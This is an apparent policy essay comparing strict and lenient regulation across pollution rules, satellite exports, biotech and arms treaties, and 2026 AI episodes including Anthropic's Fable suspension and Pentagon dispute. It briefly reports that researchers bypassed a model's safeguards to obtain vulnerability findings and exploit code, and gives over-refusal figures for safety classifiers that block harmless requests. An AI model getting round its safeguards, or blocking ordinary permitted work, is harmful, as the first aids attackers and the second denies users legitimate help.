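The Accord on Super Intelligence is less demanding than either law. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four commitments. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they do not hack other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor should check them again, and an independent board committee should oversee the whole arrangement.

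The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for a company that breaks it. Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. In the basic model, the expected penalty for breaking the Accord is close to zero, apart from embarrassment and the risk of provoking legislation.

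The Accord had no deadlines for its first two months. On 3 December, after a meeting with the six companies, the White House announced some. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls should follow by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes wording that each company "will aim to" have a board committee review its compliance by that date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

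No company has therefore faced a deadline yet, so a clean record in early December is not evidence that the Accord works. The Accord is a shallow agreement in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, because much of what Anthropic and OpenAI promised was close to what they were already doing. Both companies already had teams that tested their models for dangerous abilities.

### Whether companies ignored the stricter AI rules more

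As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, stricter rules have not led to less compliance so far. The clearest accusation of a breach concerns SB 53, which is milder than the EU's Act and lets companies choose their own commitments. The Act has the largest fines and the most demanding duties, yet most leading American developers signed its code a year before the Commission could punish anyone. OpenAI is accused of breaking SB 53 but signed both the EU's code and the Accord, so a general unwillingness to obey strict rules does not explain the pattern.

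The number of accusations is a poor measure of compliance, though, because outsiders can spot a breach of SB 53 more easily than a breach of the Act or the Accord. Anyone can compare OpenAI's published framework with its published test results, as the Midas Project did to make its case. Under the Act, companies send their answers to the AI Office in private, and under the Accord they need not publish what their auditors find. Some violations of the stricter Act may therefore have gone unnoticed.

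Companies have succeeded in changing strict rules and have had less reason to ignore them. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, legislators weakened SB 53, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules before they applied to anyone. Something similar happened with the American limits on workplace toxins that Reynolds described. A rule that never takes effect protects nobody, as critics of strict rules could fairly say, but this is a political problem. It needs a different remedy from the additional inspectors and larger fines that a government can use to reduce disobedience.

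The three rules have not yet tested the compliance claim in the most important case, because none of them caps how capable a model may be or makes every developer wait before using a new one, as Amodei proposes. They require companies to assess, document and monitor their models, which takes some time and money. A company that obeyed a cap might fall behind its competitors, so its willingness to complete the EU's paperwork is little evidence that it would obey one.

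## What strict rules cost the firms and countries that obey them

Manufacturers have complained since the 1970s that strict pollution laws put them at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. Economists have tested this claim more thoroughly for pollution laws than for any other rules, though industries such as steel and paper differ greatly from nanotechnology and AI.

### Relocation and innovation

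The pollution haven hypothesis predicts that strict rules drive production to places with laxer ones. Suppose two steelmakers differ only in the pollution rules they face. The one under stricter rules has higher costs, loses customers to the other and builds its next plant abroad. If the pollutant is carbon dioxide, which does the same harm wherever it is emitted, the strict country also loses some of the benefit of its rules, because emissions rise abroad as they fall at home.

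Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, point out that none of these effects occur when competing firms face identical rules, so the hypothesis is about firms or countries that follow stricter rules than their competitors.

Porter and van der Linde argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995) that strict rules can make firms more competitive. In their view, companies routinely miss profitable improvements because managers have limited attention and poor information. Pollution is often raw material that a factory has paid for and thrown away, so a rule that makes managers look at their waste can save the company money.

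Most of their evidence consists of case studies. When regulators required Dow Chemical to close some wastewater ponds, the company spent $250,000 redesigning the process and saved $2.4 million a year. Raytheon had to stop cleaning its circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists first thought this impossible, then found a replacement that cost less to use and improved the boards' average quality.

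Porter and van der Linde also argued, contrary to the Foresight guidelines, that a strict rule can leave a firm better off than a mild one. A factory can meet a mild rule by putting a filter on the end of a pipe, but a strict rule may force it to redesign the whole process. If the filter costs 10 and saves nothing, while the redesign costs 30 and saves 35, the factory is 15 better off under the strict rule.

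It is easy to pick case studies of this kind that ended well, and Porter and van der Linde admitted that no broad tabulation of such savings existed. One of their examples, a dye works in New Jersey, raised its yield by 40% and saved $740,000 a year, but the plant eventually closed, according to a footnote. Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied in the same issue of the journal. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* reports that they compared the $102 billion the United States spent on pollution control in 1992 with estimated savings of less than $2 billion.

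The estimate probably misses some savings, since a firm whose product improves is unlikely to record the improvement under pollution control. But the true savings would have to be about fifty times the recorded ones for strict rules to pay for themselves on average.

### How large the losses were

Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed studies of what happened after governments tightened their rules. They found that strict rules reduce trade, employment and productivity in the short run and influence where firms put their plants, especially in a few industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These effects are small compared with the general trends in production. Strict rules also lead firms to invent cleaner technology, but the benefits don't appear to outweigh what the rules cost the firms.

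Relocation is probably rare because complying costs too little to justify abandoning a plant. In 2005 the average American manufacturing plant spent 0.4% of its turnover on environmental rules, according to figures that Dechezleprêtre and Sato cite, and plants in paper, steel and oil refining spent about 1%.

Some firms pay much more than the average. One study in the review estimates that the European Union's carbon market raised material costs by 5 to 8% for the power, cement, and iron and steel companies it covered. Another found that a 1990 change to American air pollution law had no effect on the running costs of cement plants but added $5 million to $10 million to the cost of building a new one. A rule that makes it more expensive to enter a market protects the companies already in it, and some commenters suspect the large AI companies of wanting that protection.

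Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson published one of the larger estimates in 2012. American law sets much stricter rules for counties with dirty air than for counties with clean air, so they compared similar factories in the two groups. After correcting for price changes and factory closures, they estimated that the strict rules reduced productivity at polluting plants by 4.8%.

The evidence on treaties also points to a small loss. In *The Short and Long-Run Effects of International Environmental Agreements on Trade*, Ederington, Paraschiv and Zanardi (2018) used industry-level data on trade between pairs of countries and allowed for possible differences between countries that ratify such agreements and those that don't. They found that ratifying an agreement slightly reduced the exports of a country's median manufacturing industry and shifted the country's exports towards cleaner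 goods.

These studies may understate the cost. Surveys of spending on pollution control cover only the firms that survived, and a strict policy can look harmless because the government has exempted its most important exporters. The studies also measure a different kind of loss from the one that worried the Foresight drafters. A steelmaker that falls 2% behind can carry on for decades, but a country that falls slightly behind in a decisive military technology may not be able to.

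### American satellites after 1999

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a communications satellite built by the American company Loral crashed just after launch. Loral engineers helped investigate, and many in Congress came to believe that American companies were teaching China how to build better missiles. Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as weapons, starting in March 1999. Manufacturers then needed a State Department licence to sell one abroad, and often to discuss its technical details with a foreign customer.

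The American share of the market then fell. In one widely repeated count, it went from 83% in 1999 to 50% within a decade. The Satellite Industry Association, the manufacturers' own trade body, reported a fall from about 63% to about 42%. The two counts start twenty points apart, so they are imprecise, but even the smaller fall is much larger than the effects economists have found for pollution rules.

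The export rule was probably only one cause. Telecommunications companies cut their orders after the crash of 2000, and European manufacturers were improving anyway. The market is also very small. If customers order twenty large satellites in a year, a contract for one of them accounts for five percentage points of market share.

Still, some foreign companies clearly did respond to the rule. Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian manufacturer, marketed a satellite as free of American parts so that it could sell it without an American licence. China bought one of these modern satellites, Chinasat 6B, and launched it on a Chinese rocket in 2007.

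The satellite case therefore comes close to what the Foresight drafters predicted. The United States acted alone, it had capable competitors, and the buyers it wanted to restrict could go elsewhere. In 2013 Congress allowed the president to relax the rule, and most commercial communications satellites came off the weapons list in November 2014, though the change did not apply to sales to China. By then the rule had restricted American manufacturers for more than fifteen years, long enough for foreign suppliers to learn to do without American companies.

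### Stem cells and dangerous pathogens

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated how much the policy held back American science by counting the later papers that built on the field's main discoveries. They compared American with foreign output before and after the policy, and used another field of biology as a control. These comparisons help separate the policy's effect from a worldwide boom in stem cell research or a general change in American biology.

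"Growing Stem Cells" (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates that American research on human embryonic stem cells fell 35 to 40% below the expected level after the United States limited federal funding for it in 2001. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and it shrank afterwards even though the policy stayed in force until 2009. Researchers at elite American universities and American researchers with foreign partners led the recovery.

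The policy restricted funding but left the research legal, so a rich university could find another donor or a colleague in Britain. A ban would have closed both routes at home. The study also counts papers, and those are weak evidence of which country would have developed a treatment first.

After someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress passed laws that required laboratories holding dangerous pathogens to register, restrict access to the organisms and submit their staff to security checks. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues, 2010) traced publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the laws did not restrict, as a control.

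The number of papers and authors in these fields grew, although critics had expected the fields to shrink. The network of institutions working together also grew, because the government was spending heavily on biodefence. But each paper took roughly two to five times as much funding as before, and scientists entered and left these fields faster than they did the control field.

Some of the increase in cost per paper may have come from the sudden growth in funding, which pays for new buildings and for teams new to the subject and so would buy fewer papers per dollar even if the security rules had stayed the same. If the rules did cause much of the increase, a government willing to pay several times as much for its research can still have both strict rules and rising output, but a poorer country might have had to choose between them.

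### Recombinant DNA and human insulin

The recombinant DNA guidelines, which even private laboratories followed, caused at least one research team considerable trouble. In 1978 several American teams were trying to make bacteria produce human insulin. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard planned to use DNA copied from human cells, which the guidelines allowed only under the highest level of containment. The team could not get access to a suitable American laboratory, so it flew to Porton Down, a British military research site, to do the work.

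The young company Genentech and its partners at the City of Hope, a Californian medical centre, assembled the gene from chemicals instead. The guidelines were much less demanding about synthetic DNA. Genentech and its partners announced success in September 1978. Gilbert's team was working at Porton Down that month, but found that it had contaminated its samples with rat DNA. Genentech might have won anyway, but the rule clearly favoured its method and made the work slower and less convenient for Gilbert's team.

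The United States kept its lead because the winner was also American. Britain and other countries had adopted similar guidelines, so a foreign laboratory could not easily get ahead by being less careful. The National Institutes of Health also relaxed the rules over the next few years. American regulators approved the new insulin in 1982, and the American biotechnology industry went on to lead the world.

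### Temporary and lasting losses

Stem cell researchers partly caught up while the restriction was still in force, but satellite makers had much more difficulty. This is probably because American scientists can learn from a stem cell discovery published in Singapore, whereas a French company that learns to build satellites without American parts keeps both the know-how and the customer.

Even a short delay could do permanent harm if a rival gained a decisive military advantage during it. In that case, a leader that fell behind for two months and then caught up would have recovered too late, though an economist looking back over a decade would call the loss temporary. Drexler feared this kind of loss, and we can't estimate how likely it is from the studies of steel, stem cells and pathogens.

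Delays caused by strict rules do not always do lasting harm. Genentech beat Harvard to human insulin, but Harvard's biologists were not permanently shut out of biotechnology. Similarly, for most uses of AI, a customer who gets a better model three months late is no worse off after that.

### What AI companies pay to comply

Estimates of the cost of AI laws are rough, and the best known dates from 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission expected a company selling a high-risk system worth about €170,000 to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance, and perhaps another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. The total is 5% to 9% of the system's value, many times the share of turnover that American paper mills spend on pollution rules. But the estimate predates the Act's duties on general-purpose models, and the EU has since postponed the high-risk rules.

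The developers of the largest models can spread the cost of compliance over far more revenue. A hypothetical team of 100 people, at $500,000 each, working to satisfy both the EU and California would cost one of these developers $50 million a year. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, quotes a Financial Times report that Anthropic's annualised revenue (current sales projected over a full year) had reached $65 billion in July. The team would cost less than 0.1% of that, and even one ten times as large would cost less than 1%.

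Paperwork is a smaller burden than delay. A rule that makes a company wait, as Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days would, uses up its lead over competitors, and compliance budgets don't include that loss.

The extra computing that safeguards need is easier to measure. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read a model's conversations and block the dangerous ones. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer users and led the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. A year later, Anthropic's researchers described a system that needed one-fortieth as much computing as their baseline classifier and refused 0.05% of ordinary requests.

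This fits the more modest of the two kinds of innovation that Porter and van der Linde describe, in which a firm finds a cheaper way to clean up but improves nothing else. It still helps the case for strict rules, because a safeguard that uses a quarter of the computing budget one year may use very little the next. The figures cover only the cost of answering users, not the researchers' time or anything a developer might lose by slowing its training.

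### A well-guarded model at the top of the rankings

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with the strongest safeguards it had applied to any model. The Next Web reported that Fable topped the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on coding tests by double-digit margins. These results alone do not show that safeguards have no drawbacks.

The rankings compare Fable with other companies' models, though. Measuring what Anthropic lost by adding safeguards would require comparing Fable with what the company could have offered without them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives some idea of that difference. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards against hacking. Those people would otherwise have done other work, perhaps improving the model.

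Strict safety rules also burden users. Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. A programmer who asks for help finding a security flaw may therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable but fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations for defensive work. A security researcher could measure part of the burden on users by giving Fable and Mythos 5 the same tasks, which would be much more informative than a leaderboard.

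### Nineteen days without Fable

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable and Mythos by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. This was an unusually clear case of a strict rule that applied to the leader. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern.

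Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Its other models stayed available. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Once the request became a legal order, Anthropic obeyed immediately, although it disagreed.

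The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that several could identify the same flaws and that every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. If Anthropic is right, the order kept very little from foreign hackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but its claim is specific enough for others to check.

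On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back on 1 July, after nineteen days. As conditions, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

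Some of the burden continued after the suspension ended. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most advanced models, staff to help test them and a large amount of computing power.

### Whether rivals gained

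Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses and tracks what they buy, has published data that show no sign that OpenAI gained when Fable was switched off. OpenAI had the best opportunity to gain because GPT-5.5 became the strongest model that most developers could use. *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that in June, when Fable was unavailable for more than half the month, the share of American businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points to 42.4%, while OpenAI's share fell by 0.1 points to 39.5%. Anthropic's share then rose to 43.5% in July (Ramp, *Cracks in the AI Thesis*) and 43.8% in August (Ramp, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*).

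A business that bought less from Anthropic in June but kept its subscription would still count as a customer in those figures. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* measures spending instead, and its data fit a temporary loss better. Among the card customers of Slash, a financial technology company, Anthropic had 48% of spending on AI platforms in June and OpenAI had 50%. In July, Anthropic had 68% and OpenAI had 30%. But a few large bills can shift these shares, and total AI spending in the same data fell by about 40% between May and June before doubling in July, so we can't safely attribute the whole change to Fable.

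OpenAI could not fully exploit the gap either. At the government's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delayed the public launch. For part of June, the two leading American developers were both restricted, so the situation was closer to a common rule than it appears from the order to Anthropic alone.

Fable's absence may have mattered little to businesses because they bought little of it when it returned. In its first month back, it accounted for 6% of the tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic, and 11.4% of their spending with the company. Ramp attributes the low demand to Fable's price, which was twice that of OpenAI's best model. If Fable had brought in 11.4% of Anthropic's total revenue of $65 billion a year, nineteen days without it would have cost Anthropic about $390 million, or 0.6% of a year's sales.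 The actual loss was probably smaller, because many customers could use Opus instead.

In China, Zhipu AI released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the shutdown, and the company's founder emphasized the model's openness. Zhipu's shares rose 32.8% on the next trading day, according to Caixin's *New Model Sends Zhipu AI’s Stock Soaring* (2026). In Shen's *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said the market had "immediately understood the opening that Anthropic just created".

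Investors may simply have liked the new model, since both pieces of news reached them over the same weekend. The shares had also fallen sharply in the previous fortnight. Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026) reported that Zhipu had fallen 45% from its peak on 29 May, and after the jump the price was still 27% below that peak.

Few American businesses switched to Chinese models. Ramp's closest measure is the share of AI-buying businesses that use platforms offering many open and Chinese models. That share rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June and 6.1% in July, but it had started growing long before the order. In June, 93% of the businesses on these platforms were also paying Anthropic.

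The order targeted foreigners, however, and both Ramp and Slash mainly track American businesses. A bank in Frankfurt or a software company in Bangalore had more reason to look for another supplier, because it had just learned that the US government could cut it off without notice. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to build its own AI. Fortune pointed out that users can run open models on their own computers, where neither the developer nor a government can withdraw them.

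Foreign customers responded to the satellite rules over years, by paying for suppliers that did not depend on an American licence. If they respond to the Fable order in the same way, American companies will lose contracts they never get to bid for, and sales figures for the summer of 2026 would be too early to show the loss.

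## Whether breaking arms agreements has brought military advantage

Drexler and Reynolds thought the main danger of obeying a ban was military, and the history of arms control allows a partial test of that fear. In the cases below, states gained surprisingly little from cheating in secret and usually gained more by staying outside an agreement or leaving it openly.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

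President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the treaty that banned them, and Joy cited this as a precedent. Trials over the Pacific had shown that aircraft could spread germs across a very large area, so the weapons he gave up probably worked. But he gave up little power, because he could still answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were also far cheaper than nuclear ones, so a country with a large nuclear arsenal had good reason to discourage poorer countries from making them.

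The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 took effect in 1975. Harris explains in *Dual-Use Threats* that it bans biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. A laboratory may grow a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but not enough to fill bombs. Harris considers the treaty's biggest weakness to be the lack of any meaningful way to check compliance. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

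The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its biological weapons programme into the largest in the world. At its peak some 65,000 people worked on it in dozens of facilities. Much of it was hard to spot because it shared buildings with research on drugs and other civilian products. Biopreparat, the civilian arm, worked on germs that would resist antibiotics and vaccines.

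In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that plausible. Better evidence came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, fled to Britain in 1989, fourteen years after the treaty took effect. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, reached the United States in 1992, and President Yeltsin admitted that year that the programme had existed.

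It is hard to find any military advantage that the Soviet Union gained from its secret biological weapons programme. A secret weapon cannot deter a rival who doesn't know about it. Alibek said that the programme had prepared plague and smallpox for long-range missiles, but a country that can land such a missile on a city can instead arm it with a nuclear warhead, which would work at once and would not start an epidemic that might spread back home. The germs might have been useful for untraceable sabotage, but there is no public evidence that the Soviet Union used them this way.

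Obeying the Biological Weapons Convention did not cause the United States to lose any war or crisis. American preparations fell short in one respect, because in 1991 the army had enough anthrax vaccine for only some of the troops facing Iraq. Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin. The treaty allows vaccines, so the shortage resulted from neglecting defence, not from the ban. Iraq, which had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it, did not use its biological weapons and lost the war anyway.

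The critics have a stronger case on compliance. By the late 1980s American officials said that ten countries had biological weapons programmes, up from four when the treaty was concluded, and nearly all of the ten had signed or ratified it. These accusations came from one government and not all were proved, but a ban that ten governments may have ignored or evaded was not working well.

The compliant states responded slowly. In 1994 the treaty's members began work on a protocol that might include inspections. According to Harris, the White House wanted binding measures that would make cheating riskier, while other parts of the American government wanted to protect secret biodefence work and the drug and biotechnology industries from intrusive checks. President George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft in July 2001 because it did not want inspectors in American laboratories, even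 though the United States had the most to fear from cheating.

The lack of inspection also made honest behaviour hard to recognise, because a government that had given up biological weapons could not invite inspectors to confirm it. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's renunciation and assumed that the Americans were still working on such weapons in secret.

### Japan and the naval treaties

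In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships, and Japan could keep 315,000, or 60% as much. All five largely stopped building battleships for ten years. New battleships were limited to 35,000 tons each and new cruisers to 10,000. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed in London to cap their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well.

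The interwar naval treaties did not provide for inspectors. Each navy reported the size of its ships, and the others relied on naval attachés, spies and luck to check the figures. The British learned that an Italian cruiser was heavier than the treaties allowed when it stopped at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936.

Japan also understated the size of its ships. It declared its Mogami-class cruisers, which it began building in 1931, at 8,500 tons, but the finished ships were well over 10,000. They carried six-inch guns, as the rules for light cruisers required, but the navy later used the same mountings for eight-inch guns. The 1930 treaty allowed Japan 108,400 tons of heavy cruisers and the United States 180,000. If every Japanese heavy cruiser had been 10% heavier than declared, Japan's tonnage would have risen from 60% of the American limit to 66%. The extra tonnage would have been useful in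 a close battle but would not have decided a war.

The effort to fit more weapons into small hulls also made some ships dangerous to their own crews. The torpedo boat *Tomozuru*, which Japan had made small enough to be exempt from the limits, capsized in a storm in 1934, killing about 100 men. The navy then had to rebuild many other top-heavy ships and strengthen the Mogami class, whose hulls had buckled from firing their guns and from heavy seas.

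Japan gained more by leaving the naval treaties. It gave notice at the end of 1934, walked out of a new round of talks in January 1936 and was free of all limits a year later. It then laid down two battleships of more than 60,000 tons, *Yamato* and *Musashi*, and two large aircraft carriers, *Shōkaku* and *Zuikaku*, that would have exceeded its old limit. The battleships achieved little before American aircraft sank them. The carriers were two of the six that attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, when Japan had ten carriers and the American Pacific fleet had three.

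The United States, Britain and France had prepared for Japan's exit by including "escalator" clauses in a new treaty in 1936. These clauses let them raise the treaty's limits if a country outside it built bigger ships. Japan would not accept the new 14-inch limit on battleship guns, so the limit rose to 16 inches in 1937. In 1938 Japan refused to say what it was building, and the three governments raised the limit on battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. The United States designed its Iowa-class battleships to the new limit.

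American shipbuilding then decided the outcome. By the end of the war the United States had commissioned 17 large carriers of the Essex class alone, far more than Japan could build. The treaties Japan abandoned had protected it by holding back the richer power more than the poorer one, which is why the Japanese navy minister Katō Tomosaburō had accepted the 60% ratio in 1922.

Obeying the treaties did put the Americans at some disadvantage. In 1922 they had promised not to strengthen their bases in the western Pacific, and Japan captured one of them, Guam, within three days of Pearl Harbor. But Congress refused to improve Guam's harbour in 1939, when the promise no longer applied. Congress had also declined for years to pay for all the ships that the treaties allowed, which weakened the fleet of the early 1930s far more than Japan's cheating did.

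### Intermediate-range missiles

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had much stricter checks than the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States and the Soviet Union could inspect each other's missile bases at short notice, and each kept inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. But the right to inspect lasted only thirteen years, and after it ended in 2001 each country relied on satellites and other intelligence.

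American officials later concluded that Russia had begun testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s. They said Russia had exploited a treaty exception that let a country test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. By their account, Russia first fired the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired it a shorter distance from a lorry. Each test could look legal, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile of banned range. Russia denied this and said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres.

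By early 2019 American officials thought that Russia had deployed almost 100 of the missiles. The missiles are carried on lorries that can hide in forests, and they could threaten European capitals from deep inside Russia. The gain was modest, because Russia could already hit the same places with missiles from ships and aircraft, which the treaty allowed. Unlike the Soviet biological weapons, the missile has proved usable. Ukraine's foreign minister said in October 2025 that Russia had been firing it at his country. By then the treaty had ended, so Russia was no longer violating it.

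In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It left the treaty in August 2019, roughly a decade after Russia began testing the new missiles. Throughout that time it had its own missiles on ships and aircraft, so it was not defenceless against the Russian ones.

China gave the United States a stronger reason to leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. China had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of ground-launched missiles that could strike American bases and ships in the western Pacific. In 2017 the commander of American forces in the Pacific told Congress that about 95% of China's missiles would have violated the treaty if China had been a member. Russia had also complained about its neighbours' missiles. In 2007 Russia and the United States jointly invited every other country to join the ban,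 but no country that would have had to give up missiles accepted.

China therefore gained far more by staying outside the treaty than Russia did by violating it. But the treaty explains only part of why the United States lagged in these missiles. After leaving it, the United States took nearly five years to send a launcher for them to Asia, to the Philippines in April 2024. It had to develop the weapon and find an ally willing to host it, so a country that gives up a restraint can't expect to catch up straight away.

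### Armed drones

With drones, nobody needed to break the rules. The Missile Technology Control Regime is an understanding among 35 members that they will not spread missiles suited to delivering weapons of mass destruction. Seven Western governments set it up in 1987. Its strictest category covers any missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all requests to export these, but no inspector checks that they do, and each government issues its own licences.

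The American Reaper drone falls into that category, and for years the United States sold armed Reapers only to a few close allies such as Britain. American policy was often stricter than the regime required, because officials also turned down requests for smaller drones. Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, both American partners, bought armed drones from China instead.

China is not a member of the regime, but a member could have exported most of China's best-selling drones under its rules. The Wing Loong II carries 480 kilograms, just below the threshold. Turkey is a member and broke no rule by selling its much smaller TB2 to dozens of countries. The political scientists Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann found that 18 countries acquired armed drones between 2011 and 2019, 11 of which bought them from China.

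The sellers gained money and influence, and some of their customers gained military power. Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy much of Armenia's armour in 2020. The Chinese drones were less impressive. Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019. Iraq had more than ten, but by then could keep only one fully working.

As with the satellite export rules, the American government held back a product that buyers could get elsewhere. Its own forces kept their drones, so it lost little military strength directly. It did lose sales, along with a say in how its partners used the weapons that it might have used to prevent civilian deaths. In 2020 it reinterpreted the regime so that slower drones would fall outside the strictest category, and in 2025 it went further by treating large drones like aircraft.

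### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department concerned a rule the company had set itself. The department began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to a court order excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. In July 2025 it chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Disagreement began that autumn, when the department wanted Claude for GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and objected to Anthropic's terms of use (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models*).

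Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security work, but it would not drop two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to include permission for "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused the day before.

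Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. The department argued that a supplier should not restrict what the armed forces may lawfully do. It also worried that an overly restricted model might stop working during an operation. Neither side could rely on much verification. Anthropic has no access to a model once the military has installed it on a national security system, so it would have had to trust the department to keep to the contract.

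Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, although he could have bought from another company. The label allows the government to exclude a company from defence contracts because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

OpenAI and xAI took much of the work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the department's head of research, as saying in September that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models. That included all the work on Maven, a Palantir-run system for analysing intelligence. The department also added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, which already had Google's Gemini and is open to 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers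 access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). By early October, about a month after its own deadline, the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

Michael said that users of Maven liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either, though he had a strong motive to say so. Another official told Vincent that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But he was complaining mainly about the limits on what those systems let him do, so his account doesn't show which model is better. The safest conclusion is that the military found adequate substitutes within about seven months.

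Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A loss of $2 billion would be only about 3% of its annualised revenue in July. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation, calling the danger to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might not have survived.

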